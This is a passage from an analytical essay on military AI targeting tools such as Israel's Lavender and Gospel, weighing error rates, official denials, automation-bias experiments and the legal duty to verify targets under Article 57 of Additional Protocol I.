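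The staff may also have relied on the same records as the software. Suppose that, besides the 30 errors they found, another 24 of the 300 people were on the list because the database attributed someone else's phone to them. Staff who looked up the phones' owners in that database would have missed all 24 errors. The true error rate would then be 18 percent.

The error rate also depends on the score required to be on the list. Suppose 10 percent of the 15,000 people with the highest scores were wrongly marked. If the army lowered the cut-off to reach 37,000 people, and 30 percent of the added 22,000 were wrongly marked, the list would contain 8,100 errors, or 22 percent. A sample from the shorter list would not have revealed the higher rate.

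The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israel routinely ran its AI systems with confidence in a target as low as 80 percent. This could fit the officers' figure, because if confidence levels were accurate and evenly spread between 80 and 100 percent, the average would be 90 percent and one in ten people would be wrongly marked. Among people marked with confidence close to the cut-off, one in five would be. The National also repeats the figures of 37,000 people and 20 seconds that Abraham published a year earlier, so it adds little support for them.

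Even if the list's error rate were known exactly, the error rate for strikes could differ. Reviewers and commanders may have removed some of the wrongly marked people, and bombs aimed at real militants may have hit the wrong homes.

### The Gospel, for buildings and sites

Habsora ("the Gospel" in Hebrew) proposes places instead of people. The IDF says Habsora combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects that may be linked to an armed group. RUSI lists drone footage, intercepted communications and open sources among the data the targeting directorate collects. The IDF requires an analyst to research each suggestion thoroughly and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it.

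The former Israeli chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said the military had once produced 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 in one day during the May 2021 operation. That is 730 times the earlier rate, but he was comparing an ordinary year with a day of war. He was also counting proposed targets, and the army may have attacked only some of them.

Earlier shortages of targets help explain why the army wanted the software. In Democracy Now!'s *Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), Abraham said that Israel had quickly run out of military targets in previous Gaza operations. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was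 not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

By 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 429 a day. At its 2021 rate, the Gospel would have proposed 3,500 in that time. Either it had become much faster or most of the targets came from elsewhere, such as lists from before the war. Ben Daniel, who regards the war as genocide, argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The totals don't show how many of the targets came from software.

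Mistakes about a building are sometimes easier to find than mistakes about a person. If the Gospel suggests a yard as a launch site, an analyst can look for the launcher in a new photograph. But if the only reason to attack a block of flats is that a militant supposedly lives there, a photograph of the flats won't show whether the resident belongs to an armed group.

### Where the two accounts conflict

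Calling Lavender a database doesn't settle whether it nominates people, because a database can rank people without any elaborate AI. An analyst with records on 1,000 men could give each man a point for every call to a known militant, every suspicious chat group and every visit to a suspected base, then sort the list by points. The list would contain only existing intelligence, as the IDF says its tools do, but if officers treated the top 50 names as targets, the database would also have nominated them.

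| Point | The IDF | Officers who spoke to Abraham | Do the accounts conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender contains | Cross-referenced intelligence | Intelligence and a score for each person | Not necessarily |
| Whether it estimates who is a militant | No, according to the April 2024 statement | Yes | Yes |
| Whether an entry is enough to justify a strike | Never, under the rules | Often treated as enough early in the war | Practice may have differed from the rules |
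| How analysts verify a target | By examining it independently | In about 20 seconds, in one officer's case | Yes, if the short reviews were common |
| Who approves the strike | A commander, after legal review | Officers acting as a "rubber stamp" | They may be describing different stages |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether Lavender estimates who is a militant. The military might distinguish a statistical prediction from a count of matching records, but a man near the top of the list would face much the same risk either way.

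Most of the other differences are between what the rules required and what the officers say they did, but the rules themselves may have changed. The IDF responded to the New York Times investigation of its looser limits on civilian deaths by saying that the fighting after the Hamas attack required "an immediate adjustment of the relevant operational regulations". It did not say that analysts could skip verification. But if it was changing its regulations that quickly, a procedure it published in June 2024 may not describe what it required in October 2023.

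### The dispute over *NAZA*

The argument resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. WBOI's review, *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), says the film includes interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel. They describe widespread use of AI to gather intelligence on potential targets, much of it faulty.

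The IDF rejected the allegations on 11 September. It said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served in the military, and that only people selected targets and approved strikes. It issued a ten-page response on 1 October, after a military representative had attended a screening. Fabian reports the main points of the response in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. The military said that AI had "never independently selected targets to strike" and that Lavender is not a list of targets approved for attack. It said that most interviewees knew only the early intelligence work, and that the film left out many of the planners, lawyers and commanders involved later. It acknowledged that errors had occurred in the war, and said its assessments of strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

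The denial that AI selects targets "independently" would still be true if an officer approved each name after 20 seconds, though the officer may have added very little to the decision.

The military's point about later stages is stronger, because an intelligence officer may not know how many of his nominations a lawyer or commander rejected. The Guardian, which co-produced the film, answered that the witnesses included people involved in operations and final authorisation. *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, a hostile opinion article in the Jewish Chronicle, replies that the film-makers described most of the witnesses as intelligence officers.

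The number of witnesses adds less support than it might seem to. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* notes that the witnesses discuss different subjects. For example, one describes an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives, and another describes soldiers burning homes. The film and the 2024 investigation are also not separate inquiries, because Abraham was behind both.

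The official statements are not independent of one another either. In September 2026, the military source in JNS described Lavender in almost the same words the IDF used in April 2024. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

### Several clues from one phone

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It also described methods that could link someone to an armed group through social contacts, shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone or address, though a single mistake can produce several of those clues.

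If a baker in Gaza sells his phone, with its number, to a member of Hamas's armed wing, the database still attributes the number to the baker.

| What the analyst reads about the baker | Where the information comes from | Who it actually describes |
|---|---|---|
| He often calls a Hamas commander | The phone's call records | The new owner |
| He belongs to a militant chat group | The phone's number | The new owner |
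| He spends his nights near a tunnel entrance | The phone's location | The new owner |
| He was at his counter at six this morning | A drone camera | The baker |

The first three entries, about the baker's contacts, membership and movements, all depend on the link between him and the number, although they look like separate evidence. He then buys another phone, which may count as a further suspicious sign even though it results from the same sale.

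An analyst could spend half an hour confirming the calls, the chat group and the locations, all of which are genuine, and still have the wrong man. The baker would also pass a 20-second check that the target is male. That check would catch the mistake only if the database had attributed the number to a woman, such as his wife.

Suppose the database links numbers to the right person 80 percent of the time, and 5 percent of the men in the area are militants. Even if the phone's user is certainly a militant, the chance that the baker is one is only

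0.8 + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.81

The first part covers cases in which the phone is his, and the second covers those in which it isn't but he is a militant anyway. Another thousand calls to the commander would leave the figure at 81 percent, because they would be evidence only about whoever uses the phone.

If drone footage shows the baker at his counter while the phone is two kilometres away, somebody else may be carrying it. Suppose this would happen in 5 percent of sightings if the phone were his and in 95 percent if it were not. One sighting would lower the chance that the phone is his from 80 to about 17 percent, and the chance that he is a militant to about 22 percent. A captured membership roll with his full name and date of birth would be independent evidence against him, provided nobody had compiled it from phone data.

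According to WBOI's review, the Israeli military can hack any Palestinian's phone in Gaza. An analyst could therefore check whether a phone had changed hands by listening to a few calls, in which people might address the new owner by name.

Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked people who were using a device that had once belonged to a militant. Abraham also reported that the army used a tool called "Where's Daddy?" to detect when a marked man had entered his family's home. If the tool followed a phone that had changed hands, it could correctly detect that someone was home and still lead the army to the wrong family.

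The IDF's published rules do not clearly require analysts to use information from outside the tool. For the Gospel, the analyst must examine the sources behind a suggestion and consider additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could follow this rule carefully and still use only the records that produced the suggestion.

### Facts that would settle the dispute

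The military could answer most of the open questions from its own records:

- What did analysts see on the screen? A score with no explanation would support the officers' account. Dated reports, with the evidence for each phone's ownership, would support the military's.
- How did each person first come to an analyst's attention? If most names came from Lavender's ranking, Lavender was nominating people in practice.
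- How often did analysts reject a name, and why?
- Did the evidence for each approved target include a fact from outside the tool, such as a sighting or a captured document?
- How long did reviews take in October and November 2023, and which written orders applied at the time?
- How many nominations did planners, lawyers and commanders reject later, and could they see how the analyst had identified the person?
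- In the sample of several hundred people, what counted as a link to Hamas, and which records did the staff use to check it?

The number of rejections would be especially useful, because a very low rejection rate would be enough to show that the reviews had missed most of the errors. If 10 of every 100 people marked by Lavender were wrongly marked and analysts rejected only two, at least eight of the 98 people they approved were wrongly marked. If analysts rejected 15, they might have caught all 10 errors, or they might have rejected 15 real militants. Telling which had happened would require knowing who had been wrongly marked.

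The IDF's 2024 statement gives no rejection figures, even after its October 2026 update. The IDF could publish weekly totals without naming a suspect or revealing a source.

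## Whether human approvers trust machine clearances too much

An Israeli analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds may trust the software too much, or may not have time to do more. Critics of military AI usually blame automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

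Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, thinks scholars too readily repeat the claim that people trust machines too much. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), he points out that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Researchers have found both tendencies in experiments, but they mostly tested recommendations, such as "this is an enemy aircraft", which are easier to question than a clearance.

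### Three meanings of "no conflict found"

A recommendation gives the reviewer something to examine. If software proposes a warehouse as a target because of the trucks at its loading doors, she can look at the trucks. With a clearance, she knows only that the software found no problem, so to doubt it she has to think of what the search could have missed.

The same message can also appear for three different reasons.

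| What happened | What a vague screen shows | What a better screen would show |
|---|---|---|
| The software searched current records and found nothing | No conflict found | No listed site within 300 metres; records confirmed last month |
| Nobody has collected records for the district | No conflict found | No records for this district |
| The connection failed halfway through the search | No conflict found | Search incomplete |

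Suppose software checks 1,000 nominations, 5 percent of which are wrong, and has good records for 900. In that group, it catches 90 percent of the 45 errors and misses four or five. For the other 100, the records are missing or the search failed, so the software clears all five wrong nominations. Those 100 nominations produce about half of the false clearances. Staff could review all 100 in 50 hours, but only if the screen showed which ones they were.

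### One target and three reviewers

Suppose again that the warehouse is a furniture depot but the database still lists it as a naval store. The software searches the no-strike list, finds no protected site nearby and clears the target.

The vetting analyst sees the clearance and assumes the software has compared the naval entry with newer records. She confirms that the satellite image shows trucks, then passes the folder on. The lawyer assumes she has confirmed that the army still uses the building, so he considers only whether a naval store would be a lawful target. The commander takes the clearance, the analyst's approval and the lawyer's advice as three separate reasons to believe the description, although nobody has checked whether the army moved out.

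If each of the three had a 50 percent chance of noticing the error, it would get past all of them 12.5 percent of the time. If each had only a 10 percent chance, because they thought someone else had dealt with it, the error would get through 73 percent of the time. Some Central Command staff reportedly made the analyst's mistake with Maven before the Minab strike.

An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related failure. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the machine's choice. But if software has already removed the competing explanations, he can't weigh them. The article presents no measurements, but its argument applies to the depot, where a commander who never learns that a haulage firm also parks there has no reason to ask about it.

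A command could reduce this problem by listing in the folder each fact that must be true for the target to be valid, who confirmed it and from what source. For the depot, the entry "army still uses the building" would have no name or source beside it.

### Strike decisions with random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found that people relied very heavily on a machine. They presented a memory task as a drone war and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before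 choosing whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory changed their answers 58 percent of the time, and the 423 people online did so 67 percent of the time. In the laboratory, participants' first answers were right in 72 percent of rounds, but only 54 percent of their final answers were right after the robot disagreed. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes. They changed their answers nearly as often for a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box as for a talking humanoid.

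In the rounds where the robot agreed, which are the closest to a clearance, participants who kept their answers became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though the agreement was random and therefore uninformative. A reviewer already inclined to approve a target might likewise gain confidence from a search that finds nothing.

The participants' trust in the robot was partly understandable, because they never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. People who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had initially been more confident (66 points) than those who changed them (49 points). Participants were also less willing to change a civilian identification to an enemy one than the reverse. This is slight evidence against Viveros Álvarez's claim that military staff working with machines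 under time pressure tend to prefer action, although Holbrook and colleagues set no deadline and tested university and online participants.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. Participants then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers.

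People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers concluded that a little knowledge of AI may encourage too much trust. But changing an answer isn't always an error, since some of the advice was right. The average participant also got only 2.65 of five practice rounds correct, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have little to lose by following advice.

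In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the comparison group. Counting only rounds in which the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated the rates at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

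The cadets answered 77 percent of practice questions correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, but the difference in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Training could explain the difference, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training against automation bias could be effective. But the researchers acknowledge that the study can't prove this. In the model, background in AI did not predict errors, so the new study does not clearly support the curve in the earlier survey.

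Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested. The researchers take this as a sign of well-adjusted trust. But they had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" source was no more accurate than the other. A manufacturer's assurances might also raise trust in its software's clearances, whether or not the software deserved it.

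Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of rounds and the public in 45 percent, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. Those figures are probably much too high. The analysis includes 516 of the cadets' roughly 519 easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

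The experiment could measure only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. Trusting a false clearance is usually an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The cadets' low error rate is encouraging, but they might do worse at noticing problems the machine missed.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of the military experiments, points towards aversion. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI targeting system, and appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted its abstract in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026).

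Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when an attack would cause heavy civilian harm. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

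This is good evidence that soldiers don't accept whatever a machine proposes, but comparing approval rates shows only which source people prefer. If half the strikes proposed by each source were justified, and officers approved 70 percent of those from human analysts and 60 percent of those from software, they would favor the analysts and still approve too many of the software's targets.

Another military study, *Robots in the moral loop*, also found little sign of blind trust. In this field study of advice on ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none wrote of following the robot blindly. But few people would describe themselves that way, so their behaviour is better evidence than their explanations.

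The results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. People relied heavily on the robot when they had glimpsed an image for less than a second and had no other information. The Israeli participants were judging whether to approve a strike, and could have their own views about the risk to civilians. A reviewer who receives a clearance may likewise have firm views about how many deaths are acceptable. But she usually has no evidence of her own about a clinic that the search missed, so on that point she is more like the people who had only glimpsed the image.

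None of the experiments reproduced a real campaign. Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble military procedure. Cadets aren't experienced targeteers, and even the Israeli personnel knew that nobody would die. Real consequences might make approvers more careful, while fatigue and pressure from superiors might make them less so. The advice in the American experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than commanders would tolerate from targeting software.

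### Why reviewers stop heeding flags

People can also dismiss a machine's correct warnings. A reviewer who investigates dozens of false alarms may stop taking the next alarm seriously. In the earlier example, the software correctly flagged 45 wrong targets and raised 48 false alarms, so nearly half its flags were correct. With 190 false alarms, only 19 percent would be.

Suppose the software correctly flags 45 wrong targets, and a tired reviewer investigates flags more or less at random, only about as often as past flags have proved correct. He would find about 22 of the 45 if there were also 48 false alarms, but only about nine if there were 190.

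Reviewers who investigate a mistaken flag usually discover the error within an hour, but those who accept a mistaken clearance may never discover it, especially if nobody visits the site after the attack. Over months of work, reviewers will therefore come to underestimate how reliable flags are and overestimate how reliable clearances are.

Accidents are harder to interpret than experiments. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof attributes this largely to automation bias, writing that the ship's Aegis system labelled the plane a fighter and the crew ignored contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected this. Until someone settles from the ship's records what Aegis reported, the case is poor evidence that people trust machines too much or too little.

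An organisation can also encourage its staff to trust a machine. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn write that established practice had favoured the automated settings. If the rules require operators to follow the machine unless they can prove it wrong, training them to be sceptical may achieve little.

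### Errors too rare to expect

A check that makes few errors may also lead human approvers to trust it too much. In 2016 Lyell and Coiera reviewed earlier research on automation bias and found that people made significantly more errors from this bias when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues cite this review but did not retest the finding, because all their participants received equally reliable advice.

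A good independent check might leave one wrong target in every 180 it clears. An approver who spends five minutes on each would handle 96 in an eight-hour day and see a wrong one about every two days. If she approved everything without looking, she would still be right 99.4 percent of the time, so neither she nor her commander could tell from her accuracy that she was catching no errors.

An approver who has seen a hundred valid targets has good reason to expect the next one to be valid, so she may look for less evidence before agreeing. An odd detail, such as a soccer pitch beside a naval store, then seems to her more likely to have an ordinary explanation than to be a sign of a mistake. Because her expectation is almost always correct, it is hard to set aside when a target is invalid.

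The cadets' low error rate may not apply to staff who use automated checks. The cadets received bad advice in half the rounds, so they had many chances to notice that something was wrong. Software that is wrong once in 180 times gives staff very few such chances, so they might rely on it more heavily than the cadets relied on their adviser.

### What four remedies would cost

Commands could slow reviewers down in several ways. The times below are invented and assume that software has cleared about 900 of 1,000 nominations and that a person must still approve each one.

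| Remedy | Time needed | Added staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Show the age and source of the data | 1 minute for each cleared target | 15 |
| Require a judgment before showing the machine's | 5 minutes each, and 30 minutes for the 5 percent that conflict | 98 |
| Insert 20 known errors | 1 hour to prepare each and 5 minutes to review it | 22 |
| Require a written reason for approval | 3 minutes each | 45 |

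Showing reviewers where information came from is the easiest safeguard to add, but it may make them readier to approve strikes. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information made people more willing to approve strikes based on machine intelligence, until they approved them as readily as strikes based on human intelligence. According to the abstract that Schneier reprinted, explanations also made people more thoughtful about the recommendations. Whether this saves lives depends on which details reviewers see. "Naval store, last confirmed in 2016" gives a reviewer a reason to stop, while three old reports copied from the same entry would only reassure her. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, summarised by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Commanders at Minab reportedly bypassed warnings about old data, so showing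 the date may not be enough without a rule that somebody must act on it.

Asking for the reviewer's judgment first may not be a stronger protection. Participants in the robot experiments gave their own answers first, and still changed them most of the time when the robot disagreed. However, Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of meal planning in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced overtrust. The results may differ because of how much people knew when they formed their first opinion. A reviewer who has five minutes and a single image may defer to the machine as easily as someone who has glimpsed a symbol.

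The command could therefore record the first reviewer's judgment and send any conflict with the software to a second person, instead of letting the first reviewer change her mind. This accounts for 23 of the 98 hours in the table. A reviewer who worked from separate evidence would be more useful than one who only answered before seeing the software's result, but giving every target a full 30-minute review would bring the total back to 500 hours.

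Planting known errors among the cleared targets would make mistakes more common. With 20 planted, about one cleared target in 37 would be wrong, and the approver would see two or three errors a day instead of one every two days. Lyell and Coiera found that people were more alert when automation was less consistent, which gives this approach some indirect support. But reviewers might learn to recognise the planted folders, so staff would have to copy the kinds of error that occur in real records. Staff would also need a reliable way to remove every planted target before it could reach an aircraft. The same exercise could help to measure the software's performance.

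A written reason is useful only if it requires new work. An approver can paste "confirmed naval facility" into 50 folders in a few minutes. If she has to name one fact from outside the target folder, such as a recent image of sailors at the gate, she has to look for it. Romeo and Conti's review supports requiring an outside fact, because it found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Finding such a fact would often take more than three minutes, so 45 hours is probably an underestimate.

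With all four measures, staff would spend about 180 more hours on every 1,000 nominations. Investigating flags takes 46 hours in the favourable example, so the total would be 226 hours, compared with 500 for full human review. The check would still save 274 hours, about 40 percent less than it would without the measures. A command that had already used the saved time to approve more targets would have to find those 180 hours elsewhere.

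## Whether automated verification meets the legal duty to take precautions

An officer who approves a strike because of a false clearance may break the law of war as well as kill the wrong people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The treaty doesn't mention software, and lawyers disagree about whether an automated check can fulfil this duty. But under each of their main arguments, a check that only rereads the nominating system's database will rarely be enough.

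### The duties in Article 57

| Provision | Duty | What it could mean for the warehouse in the port town |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in military operations | Keep records of the town's civilian sites up to date |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and that the law permits an attack on it | Find out whether the army still uses the building |
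| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | Attack at night, when the nearby school is empty |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Drop the plan if too many families are sheltering inside |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful | Stop if a new image shows furniture at the loading doors |
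| 57(3) | Choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage | Attack a rocket store outside the town instead |

The duty to verify requires the attacker to establish that the target is military. Searching a no-strike list can't do this, because it shows only whether a protected site on the list is nearby.

Article 52(2) defines a military objective as something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A three-year-old database entry shows at best that the warehouse met this definition three years ago.

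The duty to cancel lasts until the attack begins. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, accepts that some weapons, such as artillery shells, can't be called back in flight. But a force that fires several missiles in sequence may be able to reassess the target between them. Just Security argues that if nobody reassessed the Minab school before the later missiles, that raises a separate legal concern. A check that runs only when an analyst nominates a target would not help meet the duty to cancel.

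The duty of "constant care" may apply earlier than the other precautions. It covers military operations, which the official commentary on the protocol defines as activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". Updating a target database in peacetime arguably fits, because the database exists to support attacks, but a government could reply that such updates are routine administration.

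### What counts as feasible

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites a 1996 agreement on landmines and booby traps, which defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker therefore doesn't have to take every possible precaution.

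In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) considers a precaution feasible if the civilian harm it prevents outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, the need for extra staff or the escape of enemy targets. He adds that the two don't have to balance in the way the rule on excessive harm requires.

The result of his comparison depends heavily on the existing error rate. Suppose another 30-minute check on each of 1,000 nominations would take 500 staff hours and halve the number of wrong targets. If 20 percent of the nominations are wrong, the check removes 100 errors, or one for every five hours of work. If 1 percent are wrong, it removes five, or one for every 100 hours. A commander has a better argument for skipping the check in the second case, though 100 hours of staff time may still be justified if it prevents the bombing of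 a school.

### When there is doubt about a building

Article 52(3) covers objects that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. If there is doubt about whether one of them is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

This presumption helps only if someone knows the building might be a school. An officer who reads "naval store" in a database may have no doubt, so a false record can prevent the presumption from applying. A flag based on a public map or a recent image would create that doubt, and the attacker would then need evidence of military use before attacking.

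A clearance may reassure an officer who was rightly uncertain, but a search that found nothing shouldn't be enough to overcome the presumption of civilian use. The treaty doesn't give a numerical threshold for doubt, so programmers would have to choose one. If the software raised a flag only when the chance of civilian use exceeded 50 percent, it would miss many cases that a lawyer would call doubtful.

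### Why the rules bind the United States and Israel

Neither country has joined Additional Protocol I. Both are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. Jensen regards the precautions in Article 57(2) as customary and binding on every state. Wolf says only that the duty to verify is "likely" to be customary.

Just Security describes the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) as widely recognised customary law, and notes that the Pentagon's own law of war manual presumes that schools are civilian. Washington and its critics therefore have less reason to argue about whether the duty exists than about what it required on a particular day.

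### Whether the law requires a person to verify

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that Article 57 does not require human judgment. He says it prescribes "a particular analysis that must be completed", and that machines may one day complete it at least as well as people. He was writing about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. His argument should apply more easily to an automated check, because a person still approves the strike.

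The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, disagrees. It holds that the rules require the people who plan and carry out attacks to make judgments based on context. In its view, armed forces must design and use AI, including software that only advises, so that people can make those judgments.

Jensen replies that states have never agreed to such a rule. Germany and Greece support a requirement for some human control, while the Pentagon's general counsel said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Jensen also borrows an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot in bad weather can't see the target, so he relies on his briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. He does no legal analysis of his own, and nobody thinks this alone makes the attack unlawful.

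The pilot is a good example of how forces divide the work, but a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed his target. The example therefore shows that one person may rely on verification by others, not that software can replace all of them.

Critics also worry that nobody would be responsible for a machine's mistake. Jensen answers that the treaty's phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" covers commanders at every level who use a system, and he extends responsibility to those who develop, review and approve it. For an automated check, those responsible could include an officer who set a 100-metre search radius that missed a school 120 metres away.

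Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist whom Jensen quotes, points out that the law uses vague terms partly so that people can apply them to circumstances nobody foresaw, but software needs precise labels to learn from. This is a bigger obstacle to judging excessive harm than to searching for facts.

Jensen wants the law to require the "best application possible" rather than the best that people can manage. A check that compared a target with an outdated entry would fail that standard if current data were available, even if no human had been left out of the process.

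### Precautions for the software itself

Lawyers have mostly discussed what the person approving a target should do. Wolf, who has appointments at two Australian universities, looks for precautions that a force can take elsewhere. He uses the reported operation of Lavender as his example, without assuming that the reports are correct, and argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage where a civilian could end up as a target. His possible precautions include these:

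- measure how often the software wrongly marks civilians as targets
- compare the software with other methods, such as review by analysts
- choose characteristics that are more closely linked to being a lawful target
- raise the score a person or object must reach before the software proposes it
- have a person apply a test that the software has not already used
- have a person look at some of the underlying data and ask whether the proposal is plausible
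- check separately that the person at the chosen location is the one the software marked

Raising the required score can make a force miss more real targets. In one of Wolf's examples, a force that attacked only people who show every suspicious characteristic would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss half of all real targets. Wolf leaves it to the commander to weigh mistaken attacks against missed targets, and the law requires a precaution only if it is feasible. But he warns that using software with an extremely high error rate may amount to an indiscriminate attack if reviewers don't correct the errors.

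Most of these measures could also apply to software that checks nominations, but the most important error would then be a false clearance instead of a false nomination. Before relying on the software, a command would need to know how often the software clears unsuitable targets, and would have to add a test that uses information the software did not. If the software had read only the database, for example, the command could check a recent photograph for a guard at the warehouse gate.

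Natali Gbele of LMU Munich argues in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the duty to verify a target includes a duty to examine the reliability of the AI used to verify it. In her view, a commander can't comply just by having a person approve the result if opaque or poorly tested software has shaped what that person sees.

It is hard to say how much testing would be enough. Human Rights Watch points out that simulations and field trials give only a partial picture of how AI will behave in a war, and that data from one conflict may not be suitable for testing software meant for another. A rule that demanded complete knowledge would therefore exclude almost every check, including useful ones. It seems more reasonable to let an untested check flag possible problems, but not to skip any human review because the check has cleared a target. A false alarm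 takes up half an hour, while a clearance that nobody reviews could lead to an unlawful attack.

### Time pressure that a force creates for itself

Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances but says it is "not infinitely elastic". If a force chooses an AI-based method that leaves too little time to verify targets, it can't use the lack of time as an excuse. The ICRC's statement on AI doesn't address this exact problem, but it suggests a similar conclusion, because a system can't enable people to make legal judgments if it gives them a new target every few seconds.

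The argument is persuasive, though Human Rights Watch cites a law review article for it rather than a treaty provision or court judgment. The definition of "feasible" also includes military considerations, and speed can have military value. For example, a surprise attack may destroy missile launchers before the enemy moves them, which could save the attacker's own civilians.

But the need for surprise doesn't apply equally to every target. Suppose a command plans to attack 1,000 targets and has 25 reviewers, who together can review 400 targets in an eight-hour day if each target takes half an hour. It could attack those 400 first, including the launchers, and spend another day and a half reviewing the remaining 600, all fixed sites. A commander who claimed that this was infeasible would have to explain why an attack on a warehouse that had been there for 20 years could not be delayed by two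 days.

The United States decided when to begin the war, and the school at Minab was a fixed site. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the fast pace of the opening phase was given as the reason nobody sufficiently rechecked the old data. Under Human Rights Watch's argument, that pace doesn't excuse the failure.

Human Rights Watch also wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they have put safeguards in place. This is a proposal for new policy, so a force could reject it and still accept that its own haste is no excuse under existing law.

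### Whether leaving out a check could be unlawful

If feasible precautions are compulsory, a force that has a useful automated check that is easy to run may have to use it. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal came close to saying so. Wolf and Völkerrechtsblog both cite its view that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly. The committee was advising a prosecutor, so its report carries less authority than a judgment.

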